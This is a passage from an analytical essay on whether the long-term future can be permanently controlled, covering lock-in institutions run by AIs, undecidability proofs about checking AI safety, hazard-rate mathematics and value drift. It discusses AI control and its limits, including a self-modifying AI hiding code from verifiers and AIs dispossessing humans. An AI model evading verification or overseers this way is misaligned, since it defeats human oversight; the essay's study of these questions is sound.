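The bound is more useful as a check on whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A person who gives each escape even odds can't also put the chance of an uncontrolled future at one in a thousand, unless they can name another way out or think an early catastrophe is almost certain. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand with equal factors, they would have to be 90% sure of a world government, 90% sure of strong coordination if there is no world government, and 90% sure of a strong defence if both of those fail. Few people have studied the military balance in space closely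 enough to be that sure about it. Someone who refuses to use numbers also needs a reason to believe that at least one escape will work.

Being unable to rule out an uncontrolled future is very different from expecting one. A 1% probability is too high to ignore when the stakes are this large, but it still means the outcome is unlikely. Even the inputs for someone who doubts all three escapes give a lower bound of only 34% on the probability of an uncontrolled future. Someone who thinks such a future is more likely than not has to choose higher inputs, such as 0.8 for all three, or argue that the escapes would often fail even if they came about, for example because a world government might govern badly. Assadi has some sympathy for that view but says he doesn't know how to evaluate it.

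## Can future developments be controlled once and for all?

A world government, a binding agreement or a strong defence might each end harmful competition for a time. It's much more controversial whether anything could end it for good. There are four main arguments that nothing could: nobody knows enough about what is coming, later rulers can undo what earlier ones settled, any safeguard will eventually face a stronger challenger, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will behave safely.

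Whether the future can be controlled for good depends largely on how much of it someone wants to control. A government might try to keep one feature fixed, such as a ban on biological weapons or its own hold on power. Such a ban could last a million years while almost everything else changed. Settling the whole course of the future is far more ambitious, because that includes discoveries, beliefs and conflicts nobody has imagined yet.

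The future could be locked in even if no one controls it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the example of groups that set out to colonise space in different directions and can never coordinate again.

### What nobody could have known in 1712

A commenter on *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines someone in 1712 who saw the potential of Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, built to pump water out of a coal mine, and wanted to make sure its development went well. That person might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but not aircraft, nuclear weapons, the internet or Twitter's effect on American democracy. The commenter thinks any detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed and would probably have made things worse wherever it partly succeeded.

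The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover later. To conclude that nobody can control history either, we must also assume that controlling something requires predicting it.

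The premise that control requires prediction is doubtful. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it reacts to the temperature as it changes. A government could similarly enforce a ban without knowing in advance who would try to break it, as long as it recognised violations and responded in time. Popper's argument also assumes that knowledge keeps growing. A regime that stopped all research would make the future much easier to predict, though it would do enormous harm.

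Raemon, who wrote the post, agrees that nobody could have reasoned all the way through the industrial revolution. Raemon's examples of plans that went wrong include communism and the cotton gin, which Raemon says was meant to make slavery less bad but led to much more of it. Some foresight was still possible, since anyone who saw the first steam train and didn't expect everything to change was badly mistaken. Our inability to foresee the future is a strong argument against a detailed plan for all of it, but a much weaker one against trying to keep one thing fixed.

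### What successors can undo

Any arrangement meant to last needs people to maintain it. Those people eventually die or leave office, their successors inherit the power to change it, and sooner or later one of them will want to. Under British constitutional doctrine, no Parliament can bind its successors. Stricter rules only increase the number of people who have to agree to a change. The United States, for example, wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933.

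Past regimes have a poor record of lasting. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when it lost a world war. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Death may therefore matter less than it seems, because dictators usually lose power for other reasons before they die.

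New technology can also change what successors want. Farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

All these regimes depended on people who could die, rebel or change their minds. The argument extends to every future regime only if the same is true of its maintainers, which AI makes much less certain.

### Could a safeguard win every time?

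A permanent safeguard fails if even one challenger ever defeats it. The safeguard Raemon wants would have to stop AIs that copy themselves and seize whatever they can, wherever they appear. It would also need enough judgment to leave harmless but unfamiliar things alone. According to Raemon, Robin Hanson objects that such a safeguard would need an absurd amount of power. Raemon agrees and says this is why the problem is hard.

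The objection assumes that challengers will keep getting chances to become stronger than the safeguard. This is reasonable in a world of several great powers, where a new weapon can reverse a lead, but less so if one institution already rules everyone, because it can use new technology first and stop others from acquiring it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme version in which each person has a loyal AI watching them all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that they think probably matches or exceeds a human brain's. If an AI could use it as efficiently as a brain does, watching one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, roughly six times today's world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After one more decade at those rates,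 the total would be between 2% of today's world output and nearly all of it.

They doubt an institution would need to go nearly that far. It would mainly have to control very destructive weapons and stop anyone from leaving for space to build a rival. They are less sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could already be stronger when the institution first met them.

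This is a good reply to the claim that some challenger must eventually win. But it starts with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which nobody has in a distributed world.

### Why no method can check every program

The mathematical argument rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a predictor existed, you could write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

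Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this result to show that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. Their proof is a reduction, which means that it turns one problem into another:

1. Suppose you have a checker that correctly decides, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the world, and does something harmful if T ever stops.
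3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore tells you whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that catching violations is easier than certifying safety. Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. If a program breaks the rule, you'll eventually find out by running it. But if it hasn't broken the rule yet, it might still do so at the next step, however long you've watched it. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unproved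 when the paper came out in November 2026.

A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. For any rulebook, someone can write a program that searches for a proof that the rulebook approves that same program, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook approved the program, the program would open the safe, so a rulebook that never approves unsafe programs can't approve it. The program therefore never opens the safe, and the rulebook has failed to approve a safe program.

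A time limit helps because you can find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in an isolated environment. But no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but a developer may need to check only one. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny programs that experts believed would run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration proved whether each remaining program of that size halts, using a machine-checked proof, but the halting problem remains unsolvable in general.

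Developers can also refuse to run anything they can't verify. The Linux operating system includes a verifier that lets small extension programs run only if it can prove them safe. It also rejects some safe programs, but it doesn't have to classify every program correctly to be useful.

Hard cases also seem to be rare unless somebody creates them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose behaviour could be established, running each for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. This is weak evidence about advanced AI, which might try to fool the test.

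*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests building AI from parts already proved safe. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, so in principle developers could test every possible input, but in practice there are far too many. An input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Developers could instead add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. If the network runs repeatedly as part of an agent, they would also have to make the agent stop after a limited number of steps.

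The filter needs a precise definition of "unacceptable", and Melo and colleagues recognise that writing one is the main practical difficulty. A filter can easily check that a probability lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that predicts whether a business plan will ruin a country in 20 years.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting programs can't work for superintelligence, because it would use general-purpose programming languages and take the state of the world as its input. The programming language isn't a decisive obstacle. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, even though it is written in C, a general-purpose language. The variety of the world is a more serious obstacle, since a proof of safety is only as good as its description of the world the program will act in. But this is mainly a lack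 of knowledge, which we could recognize without the halting problem.

### What if the AI rewrites itself?

A proof about an AI may no longer apply once the AI modifies itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system, but argues against Melo and colleagues that this doesn't cover every finite system the AI might become. Having a second AI supervise the first wouldn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to check a fully general AI would be just as hard to verify.

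Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. A program could rewrite its greeting to users every day but be unable to alter a verified filter that removes one forbidden word. Its behaviour would keep changing, yet engineers could prove that it will never print that word.

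A more advanced AI could likewise adopt only changes proven to preserve some important property. It would have to reject many good changes because it couldn't prove them safe, so it might improve more slowly than a less careful rival, and this competition could be a bigger problem for it than computability.

### Is permanent safety like perpetual motion?

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy combines mathematical results with arguments from many other fields and concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy argues that people can make it safer but never completely safe, and that this isn't enough when a failure could end humanity. Yampolskiy also expects several AIs to be harder to make safe than one, so spreading AI among many developers wouldn't help.

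*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an interview in which Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In its account, he argued that AI systems will keep learning, changing themselves and dealing with malicious people. To stay safe, the most complex software ever written would have to be free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has ever achieved. He added that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, that a self-modifying system could store some of its code where the verifiers wouldn't see it, and that humanity would get no second chance after an existential disaster.

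The comparison is misleading because perpetual motion would violate the laws of thermodynamics, while no known law forbids lasting control. The software can have bugs, as long as none causes a catastrophe before a person or another system can correct it. That is still a very demanding standard, but engineers already build systems that tolerate faults.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a version of the same paper, he notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so one working design would refute it.

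A narrower version of Yampolskiy's argument is convincing. Nobody can be completely certain that control over an advanced AI will last. It could still last, just as a lock may hold for a century even though nobody can prove that it will. So people probably can't settle the future in the sense of guaranteeing it, but these arguments don't rule out creating an arrangement that does in fact last.

### How AI could preserve a goal

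Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "Most important century"* (2021) he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The following year, Finnveden and colleagues made a much more detailed case that lock-in is feasible. They imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AIs and give it the means to defend itself. They argue that it could pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They discuss only briefly how likely this is.

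The institution would have the advantages Assadi sees in AIs, which needn't age and can be reset if their values drift. With exact copies of its AIs all over the world, it could also survive disasters that would kill most people. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An institution of AIs should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do much of their global damage by blocking the sunlight that crops need, and AIs don't need food.

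Copying works remarkably well against random errors. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goal, and each has an independent chance of 0.001 of becoming corrupted in a given period. At the end of the period the institution compares the copies and replaces any that disagrees with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same period, which has a probability of

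3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

| Copies | Chance that the majority fails in one period | Chance of lasting 1,000 periods | Chance of lasting a million periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 37% | practically none |
| 3 | 0.000003 | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.00000001 | 99.999% | 99% |

The repairs are essential. If nobody replaced corrupted copies, each copy would have a 63% chance of being corrupted after 1,000 periods, and the majority would have a 69% chance of being wrong, so three copies would be worse than one.

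The errors also have to be independent. Suppose a single cause, such as a flaw in their shared software, has an additional 0.0001 chance per period of corrupting every copy at once. The total risk is then about 0.0001 per period, over 30 times as high as before, and adding more copies barely reduces it. If identical AIs all learn the same misleading thing, they may all change their goals in the same way, and a majority vote won't correct the error.

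### Does a preserved goal keep its meaning?

Copying can preserve the words of a goal without preserving what they mean in new circumstances. In 1899 several countries, including Germany, agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders on the ground, and its defenders argued that the agreement, whose wording had not changed, covered only projectiles.

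A similar problem could arise for an institution whose goal was to keep decisions democratic. If people could copy their minds into computers, someone might make 20 million copies of themselves before an election. The institution would have to decide whether each copy could vote. Even if it had perfectly preserved its instruction to give every person one vote, that instruction wouldn't settle whether each copy counts as a person.

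Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an AI as well as written text. The founders could discuss many difficult cases with the AI until it understood what they wanted. Whenever a new question arose, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. It could also brief several copies differently and let them debate. If their answers depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, the institution would know not to trust them.

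But a fresh copy might have to learn a lot before it could understand the question, and what it learned might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell a change of values from a reasonable response to new information. A cautious institution could avoid the arguments that caused trouble. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and every other kind of change, so that its founders' instructions never had to cover anything new. This is partly why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth.

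They are less confident that anyone can align AI with a chosen goal and keep it aligned while it learns. The institution would need AI of only roughly human ability, and its dominance would let it ban competing systems. It could therefore use safety methods too slow or expensive for a company in a race. This makes the problem easier, but nobody has solved it yet.

### One feature or the whole future?

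If people solve it, the argument from succession becomes much weaker, because the institution could keep the same maintainers indefinitely. The argument from power still applies where several rivals can overtake one another, but it doesn't show that an institution that already dominates the world must fall. The computability proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out designing systems that can be verified.

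The argument from ignorance holds up best. The founders of an institution can't say what they want in situations they can't imagine, so the more of the future they try to settle, the more they must leave to later interpretation. An instruction like "Never detonate a nuclear weapon" could keep a fairly clear meaning for a very long time, but "Let humanity flourish" would constantly need new interpretations, and the interpreters would make many of the decisions. Complete stagnation or extinction would avoid this problem, but only because almost nothing would be left to decide.

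Controlling a single feature can also require controlling others. To enforce a permanent ban on engineered pathogens, a government might have to monitor every laboratory, prevent anyone from overthrowing it and stop people from leaving for places beyond its reach. Even a perfectly enforced ban wouldn't rule out an uncontrolled future, because competition could continue in everything the ban didn't cover. To rule out such a future, an institution would have to keep competition itself within limits.

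Controlling future developments for good would take much more than one ban, though much less than a plan for everything. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could block all change except through channels its founders approved of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It would control how people made decisions without settling in advance what they decided. None of the four arguments shows that this is impossible, although the institution would still have to work out what "democratic" means in a very different world.

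The length of the future counts both for and against lasting control. If a regime has some minimum chance of falling every year, it will almost certainly fall eventually. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that if the world has a fixed chance every year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of entering such a state within 1,000 years is about 63%. That state could be a regime someone designed, but it could also be extinction or a permanent failure to coordinate.

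## If control is never final, is catastrophe certain?

If nobody can ever make the world completely safe, some risk of existential catastrophe remains in every century, and there may be a great many centuries to come. If that risk stays constant, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain, for the same reason that a regime with some minimum chance of falling each year will almost certainly fall. But catastrophe need not be certain if the risk keeps shrinking.

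### Multiplying the centuries

Let r₁ be the hazard rate in the first century, r₂ the hazard rate in the second if nothing went wrong in the first, and so on. Humanity has to get through each century in turn, so

P(surviving n centuries) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

With a constant hazard of 10% per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% after ten centuries and about 1 in 38,000 after a hundred. With a lower constant hazard, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that even a risk of 0.001% per thousand years leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years.

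If the hazard starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which falls to 81% within ten centuries and then hardly changes. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a general rule: if the danger shrinks to a fraction b of its previous level each period, the entire future is about as dangerous as 1/(1 − b) periods at the starting level. Here b is 1/2, so the entire future is about as dangerous as two centuries at 10%, and the chance of surviving those is 0.9², or 81%.

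If no century's hazard is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum of all the hazards is finite. That chance is the product of 1 − r over all centuries, where r is each century's hazard. Since 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the product can't exceed e^(−sum), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some century onwards total less than 50%. Humanity has some chance of reaching that century, because no earlier hazard is 100%. If it does, it has better than even odds of surviving from then on, because the chance of a catastrophe in any of the remaining centuries can't exceed the total of their hazards.

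| Hazard in century n | After 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | After a million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically none | none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% | none |
| 10% divided by n | 74% | 59% | 37% | none |
| 10% divided by n² | 85% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 10%, then halving | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the third row, the hazard falls forever, but so slowly that the sum still grows without limit. Catastrophe is therefore certain eventually, but humanity would still have a 19% chance of lasting a billion years.

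### Safety that people have to renew

Ord calls the goal "existential security", a place where existential risk "is low and stays low" (quoted in Aird 2020, *What is existential security?*). He wants humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, though he considers zero risk an impossible target. Aird also allows for a risk that is extremely low and roughly stable. By the formula, any constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe, but a risk of one in a million per century would still leave a 90% chance of lasting ten million years.

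Avoiding catastrophe does not require a final act of control. Suppose every safeguard lasts only a century, after which people have to replace it. If the first replacement has a 10% chance of failing, and that chance halves with each later replacement, there is about an 81% chance that no replacement ever fails, even though no safeguard is permanent.

That is still a demanding requirement. After twenty halvings, the hazard would be about one in ten million per century, and something would have to keep reducing it.

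### Is this a time of perils?

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilizations might go through a "time of perils", when they can already destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to limit the danger. On this view, risk is high now and will soon drop for good. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this, and points out in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that the dangerous period would have to be short and the risk afterwards very low. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, 11% for ten and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty.

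Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. Suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the period of high risk lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, the cut is worth about 16 extra centuries of civilization. If the period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth less than half a century. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. Spending a lot to stay alive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but much less sense if it lasts a year, because the person will almost certainly die anyway.

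Thorstad also thinks the usual reason for believing that current risk is high is a reason to doubt that it will fall later. People worry because new technologies are unusually destructive, and future technologies will probably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how. Even uniting the world under one government would raise a large country's stake in human survival only modestly. China and India each have over 15% of the world's people, so each country's stake would grow less than sevenfold. The United States has about 4%, so its stake would grow roughly 25-fold. These increases seem too small to cut risk by a factor of hundreds.

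The last step is less convincing, because incentives can have thresholds. In the earlier example of the 100 firms, a firm keeps the precaution once it bears more than a twentieth of the damage it causes, so a modest change in stakes can completely change its behaviour. But Thorstad is right that somebody has to explain why risk would fall so far and so fast.

### Could growth pay for safety?

The most detailed explanation comes from an economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). In the model, better technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption to make it safer. Risk rises at first because poor societies badly need the extra consumption and accept the danger. It later falls because, as people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they spend more on safety.

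Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the last, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity may survive. If each doubling adds the same amount, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so catastrophe is certain in the long run (third row of the table).

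In one simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk of a human-caused existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, or nearly 10% per century, and begins to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. They chose some of the inputs to make the illustration clear, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. That version treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who worry about engineered pathogens or AI usually blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also assumed that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, although each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

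The newer model largely answers the first objection, because in it technology itself raises the hazard. It doesn't answer the last one, because it assumes a planner who cares about the whole world, and no such planner exists among competing companies and states. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what happens if nobody works on safety and the hazard grows with consumption. In one variant the hazard levels off at an upper limit, but because that limit is above zero, the total hazard over time is still infinite. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2020 that even with good policy, catastrophe may be impossible to avert if growth makes the world dangerous quickly and safety research runs into diminishing returns.

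Stopping technological progress wouldn't necessarily help. If existing technologies such as nuclear weapons carry a constant risk of catastrophe, a world that stays as it is will eventually suffer one. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero. Their argument is about growth in general and offers little guidance on whether to speed up AI in particular.

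### Spreading out

Living in more places could also make humanity harder to destroy. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that the number of places can grow very slowly and still leave a good chance of surviving forever. Suppose each settlement has an independent 10% chance of dying out in any century, and the survivors replace any that are lost. With N settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is 0.1 to the power N. If people start with one settlement and add another each time the total number of centuries grows fivefold, they need only nine after 100 million years, and their chance of lasting forever is about 44%.

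The speed of repair matters as well as the number of units. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) considers two units in a space habitat, each of which fails about once in ten years. Both will be down at the same time about once in 2,600 years if repairs take a week, and about once in 18,000 years if they take a day.

As with copies of an AI's goal, the weak point is any cause that hits all the settlements together. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such causes to dominate once there are enough copies, and if that shared risk never falls towards zero, adding more copies can't save anyone. (They also note that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information, so "forever" has physical limits.)

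Thorstad uses the same point against space settlement. Colonies protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural disasters make up only a tiny part of the one-in-six existential risk that Ord estimates for this century. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could conquer the Earth and then fail against a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years away might have time to prepare, but people won't live that far apart for many millennia. Settlement could help keep risk low later, but it probably can't end a dangerous period soon.

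### Is AI a single trial?

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, as too large for a single paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligence is a danger humanity would face once, not every century. Either it is impossible, or people survive its arrival, or they don't. If they do, a benign singleton might then remove most other risks. *Time of perils* cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects AI police to be able to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

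Treating AI control as a single trial fits a sudden takeover much better than gradual, distributed progress. When many developers keep replacing their systems, each generation is another trial, and values can drift between generations. Even over a long series of trials, catastrophe is not certain if the risk falls fast enough from each trial to the next.

Another reply is that permanently high risk would also be strange. In a forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter observed that few dangers keep a one-in-four chance of killing for long. A gunshot wound or an infection, for example, either kills the patient or becomes less dangerous. Others answered that risk might go up and down, or keep rising with technology. Analogies can't settle this, but they make it hard to be nearly certain that risk will stay high.

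Thorstad wrote in the same discussion that, in most models, long-term survival requires the hazard to fall at least exponentially. The fourth row of the table shows that a slower fall can be mathematically enough, so the task is somewhat easier than he suggests.

### When the catastrophe has no date

The formula treats catastrophe as an event that either happens in a given century or doesn't, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner. This suits an asteroid or a coup, but gradual disempowerment may not happen at any one moment. Greaves's threshold for lost expected value can supply a date, but if the loss is slow, a 90% threshold can put that date many centuries later than a 50% threshold.

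Gradual harm also makes later hazards depend on earlier damage, as in the model of damage and repair. Suppose a healthy society has a 1% chance of catastrophe per century and a damaged one has a 20% chance. In each century that a healthy society survives, it also has a 10% chance of becoming permanently damaged. A society that starts healthy then has a 54% chance of surviving ten centuries, compared with the 90% implied by extrapolating the first century's hazard. If a damaged society that survives a century instead has an even chance of recovering by the next, the chance of surviving ten centuries rises to 71%.

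The product formula still holds in this example, provided each hazard is an average over the healthy and damaged societies that have survived so far. But nobody can infer the later hazards from the earlier ones, and a century without a catastrophe may have made the next century more dangerous. Efforts to reduce risk therefore have to include repairing damage, even when it doesn't yet threaten anyone's survival.

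Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three models with different assumptions about how the hazard behaves. The central estimates ranged from about 1% to about 49%, and the choice of model mattered more than the uncertainty within any of them. The highest estimate came from the model in which the hazard depends on how AI-like capabilities and governance have developed.

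### From "never final" to "doomed"

If control is never final, the risk of catastrophe in any given century never reaches zero. But catastrophe is certain only if that risk stays above some fixed level or falls too slowly, and the arguments against permanent control don't establish either. For example, if successors can undo a safeguard, it might fail in any century, but it need not be as likely to fail in the thousandth as in the first.

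If rivals keep introducing powerful technologies before anyone has tested them properly, competition might keep the chance of disaster at 0.1% or more in every century. Humanity would then have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Whether competition must have this effect is an open question about politics and technology.

People who are unsure whether the hazard will fall shouldn't conclude that catastrophe is certain. Someone who gives even odds to a constant hazard of 10% per century and to one that starts at 10% and halves every century should put the chance of surviving forever at about 41%. If humanity then survived ten centuries, they should become 70% confident that the hazard was halving, because survival would have been much less likely if it had stayed constant.

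The chance of surviving forever depends heavily on when the hazard begins to fall. If the hazard is 10% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance is 81%, and more than half of the total danger comes in the first century. If the hazard stays at 10% for five centuries before the same decline begins, the chance drops to 48%.

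## Is an uncontrolled future worse than one under permanent control?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, points out that humanity has never controlled its future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that states should grow more complex or that slavery should become common. As long as competition or random drift is strong, no generation can choose what comes later. A civilization could survive for billions of years without anyone having chosen what it became. Many people would call that a loss of control, but anyone who worries about "losing control of the future" to AI has to explain what would be lost.

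Garfinkel suggests three clearer versions of the worry:

1. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
2. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
3. Humanity might have a rare chance to take control, by coordinating strongly and then locking some things in, and might miss it.

In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world without their knowledge. Garfinkel notes that these people may not have much less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives. If they enjoy the simulation, only the first worry clearly applies to them.

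All three could come true even if AI does roughly what its users intend. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed because of politics, not because of the technology's design. Garfinkel also notes that missing a chance to take control is bad only if the people in control would have chosen something better than what happens without them.

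One reply to Garfinkel is that people can lose the chance to control the future without ever having controlled it, just as someone can lose an inheritance they never received. A stronger version is that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so the transition to advanced AI is humanity's first and last chance to shape what follows. This is less likely than AI being one chance among several, but it would matter much more if true. Both versions depend on lasting control being possible, which nobody has shown.

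### Descendants who don't share our values

Robin Hanson argues that our descendants would abandon our values even without AI. He assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would now. People could share the world with much more powerful descendants whose values appalled them. Hanson warns that their property, including any investments they hoped to retire on, might not be safe in a culture that changed so fast.

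Hanson sees only a few differences between this future and the one people fear from AI. In this future, our descendants would come from sex and parenting instead of metal and mathematics. A single AI that suddenly took over would bring faster change and be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. But if AI progress is gradual and distributed, those two differences shrink, and the main question is how much it matters what our descendants are made of.

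He also suspects that most people would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world, if they had seen them coming. A public that can suddenly picture a future full of AI might stop that change, then the next one, until progress ends.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is the step from changing cultures to changing values. Customs can change a lot while people still care about their children, their friends and their standing in the group. Garfinkel thinks human biology strongly favours some values over others, and that AI systems needn't share those biases. If he's right, the values of our human descendants would probably stay closer to ours than Hanson suggests, but those of AI systems might not.

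### Carlsmith's answers

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about AI. Hanson expects AIs to resemble people because developers will train them for jobs that people now do, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks these reasons are insufficient, because an AI can fit into the economy without having human values, and laws may no longer protect people once AIs have most of the weapons and other hard power.

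He also separates whether AIs would kill or dispossess people from whether they would create a good future. A civilization could be full of joy and still have begun with a massacre. So someone can oppose a violent takeover without a view on what the world should look like in a million years. This objection doesn't apply to an uncontrolled future that arrives peacefully.

In one answer, Carlsmith accepts Hanson's premise for the sake of argument. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, with or without AI, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to seek more control over human descendants too, rather than a reason to relax about AI.

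Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. A more useful question is whether the Greeks themselves would have approved of the changes after careful reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument could have changed his mind, preventing the abolition of slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily defend past change this way, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with it.

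Steering the future therefore doesn't have to mean freezing today's opinions or brainwashing anyone. If a boulder is about to hit a button that creates one person, and you divert it so that it creates a different person, you haven't changed anybody's mind. Carlsmith concedes that training an AI is less like this and raises more serious concerns about brainwashing. He also remains uneasy about trying to control the values of future people.

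That unease has a practical basis, because Carlsmith's answer is a reason to seek control only if people could stop harmful drift without also stopping moral progress. If ancient Greek slaveholders had controlled the future, they would probably have mistaken abolition for harmful drift and prevented it.

### When is value erosion a catastrophe?

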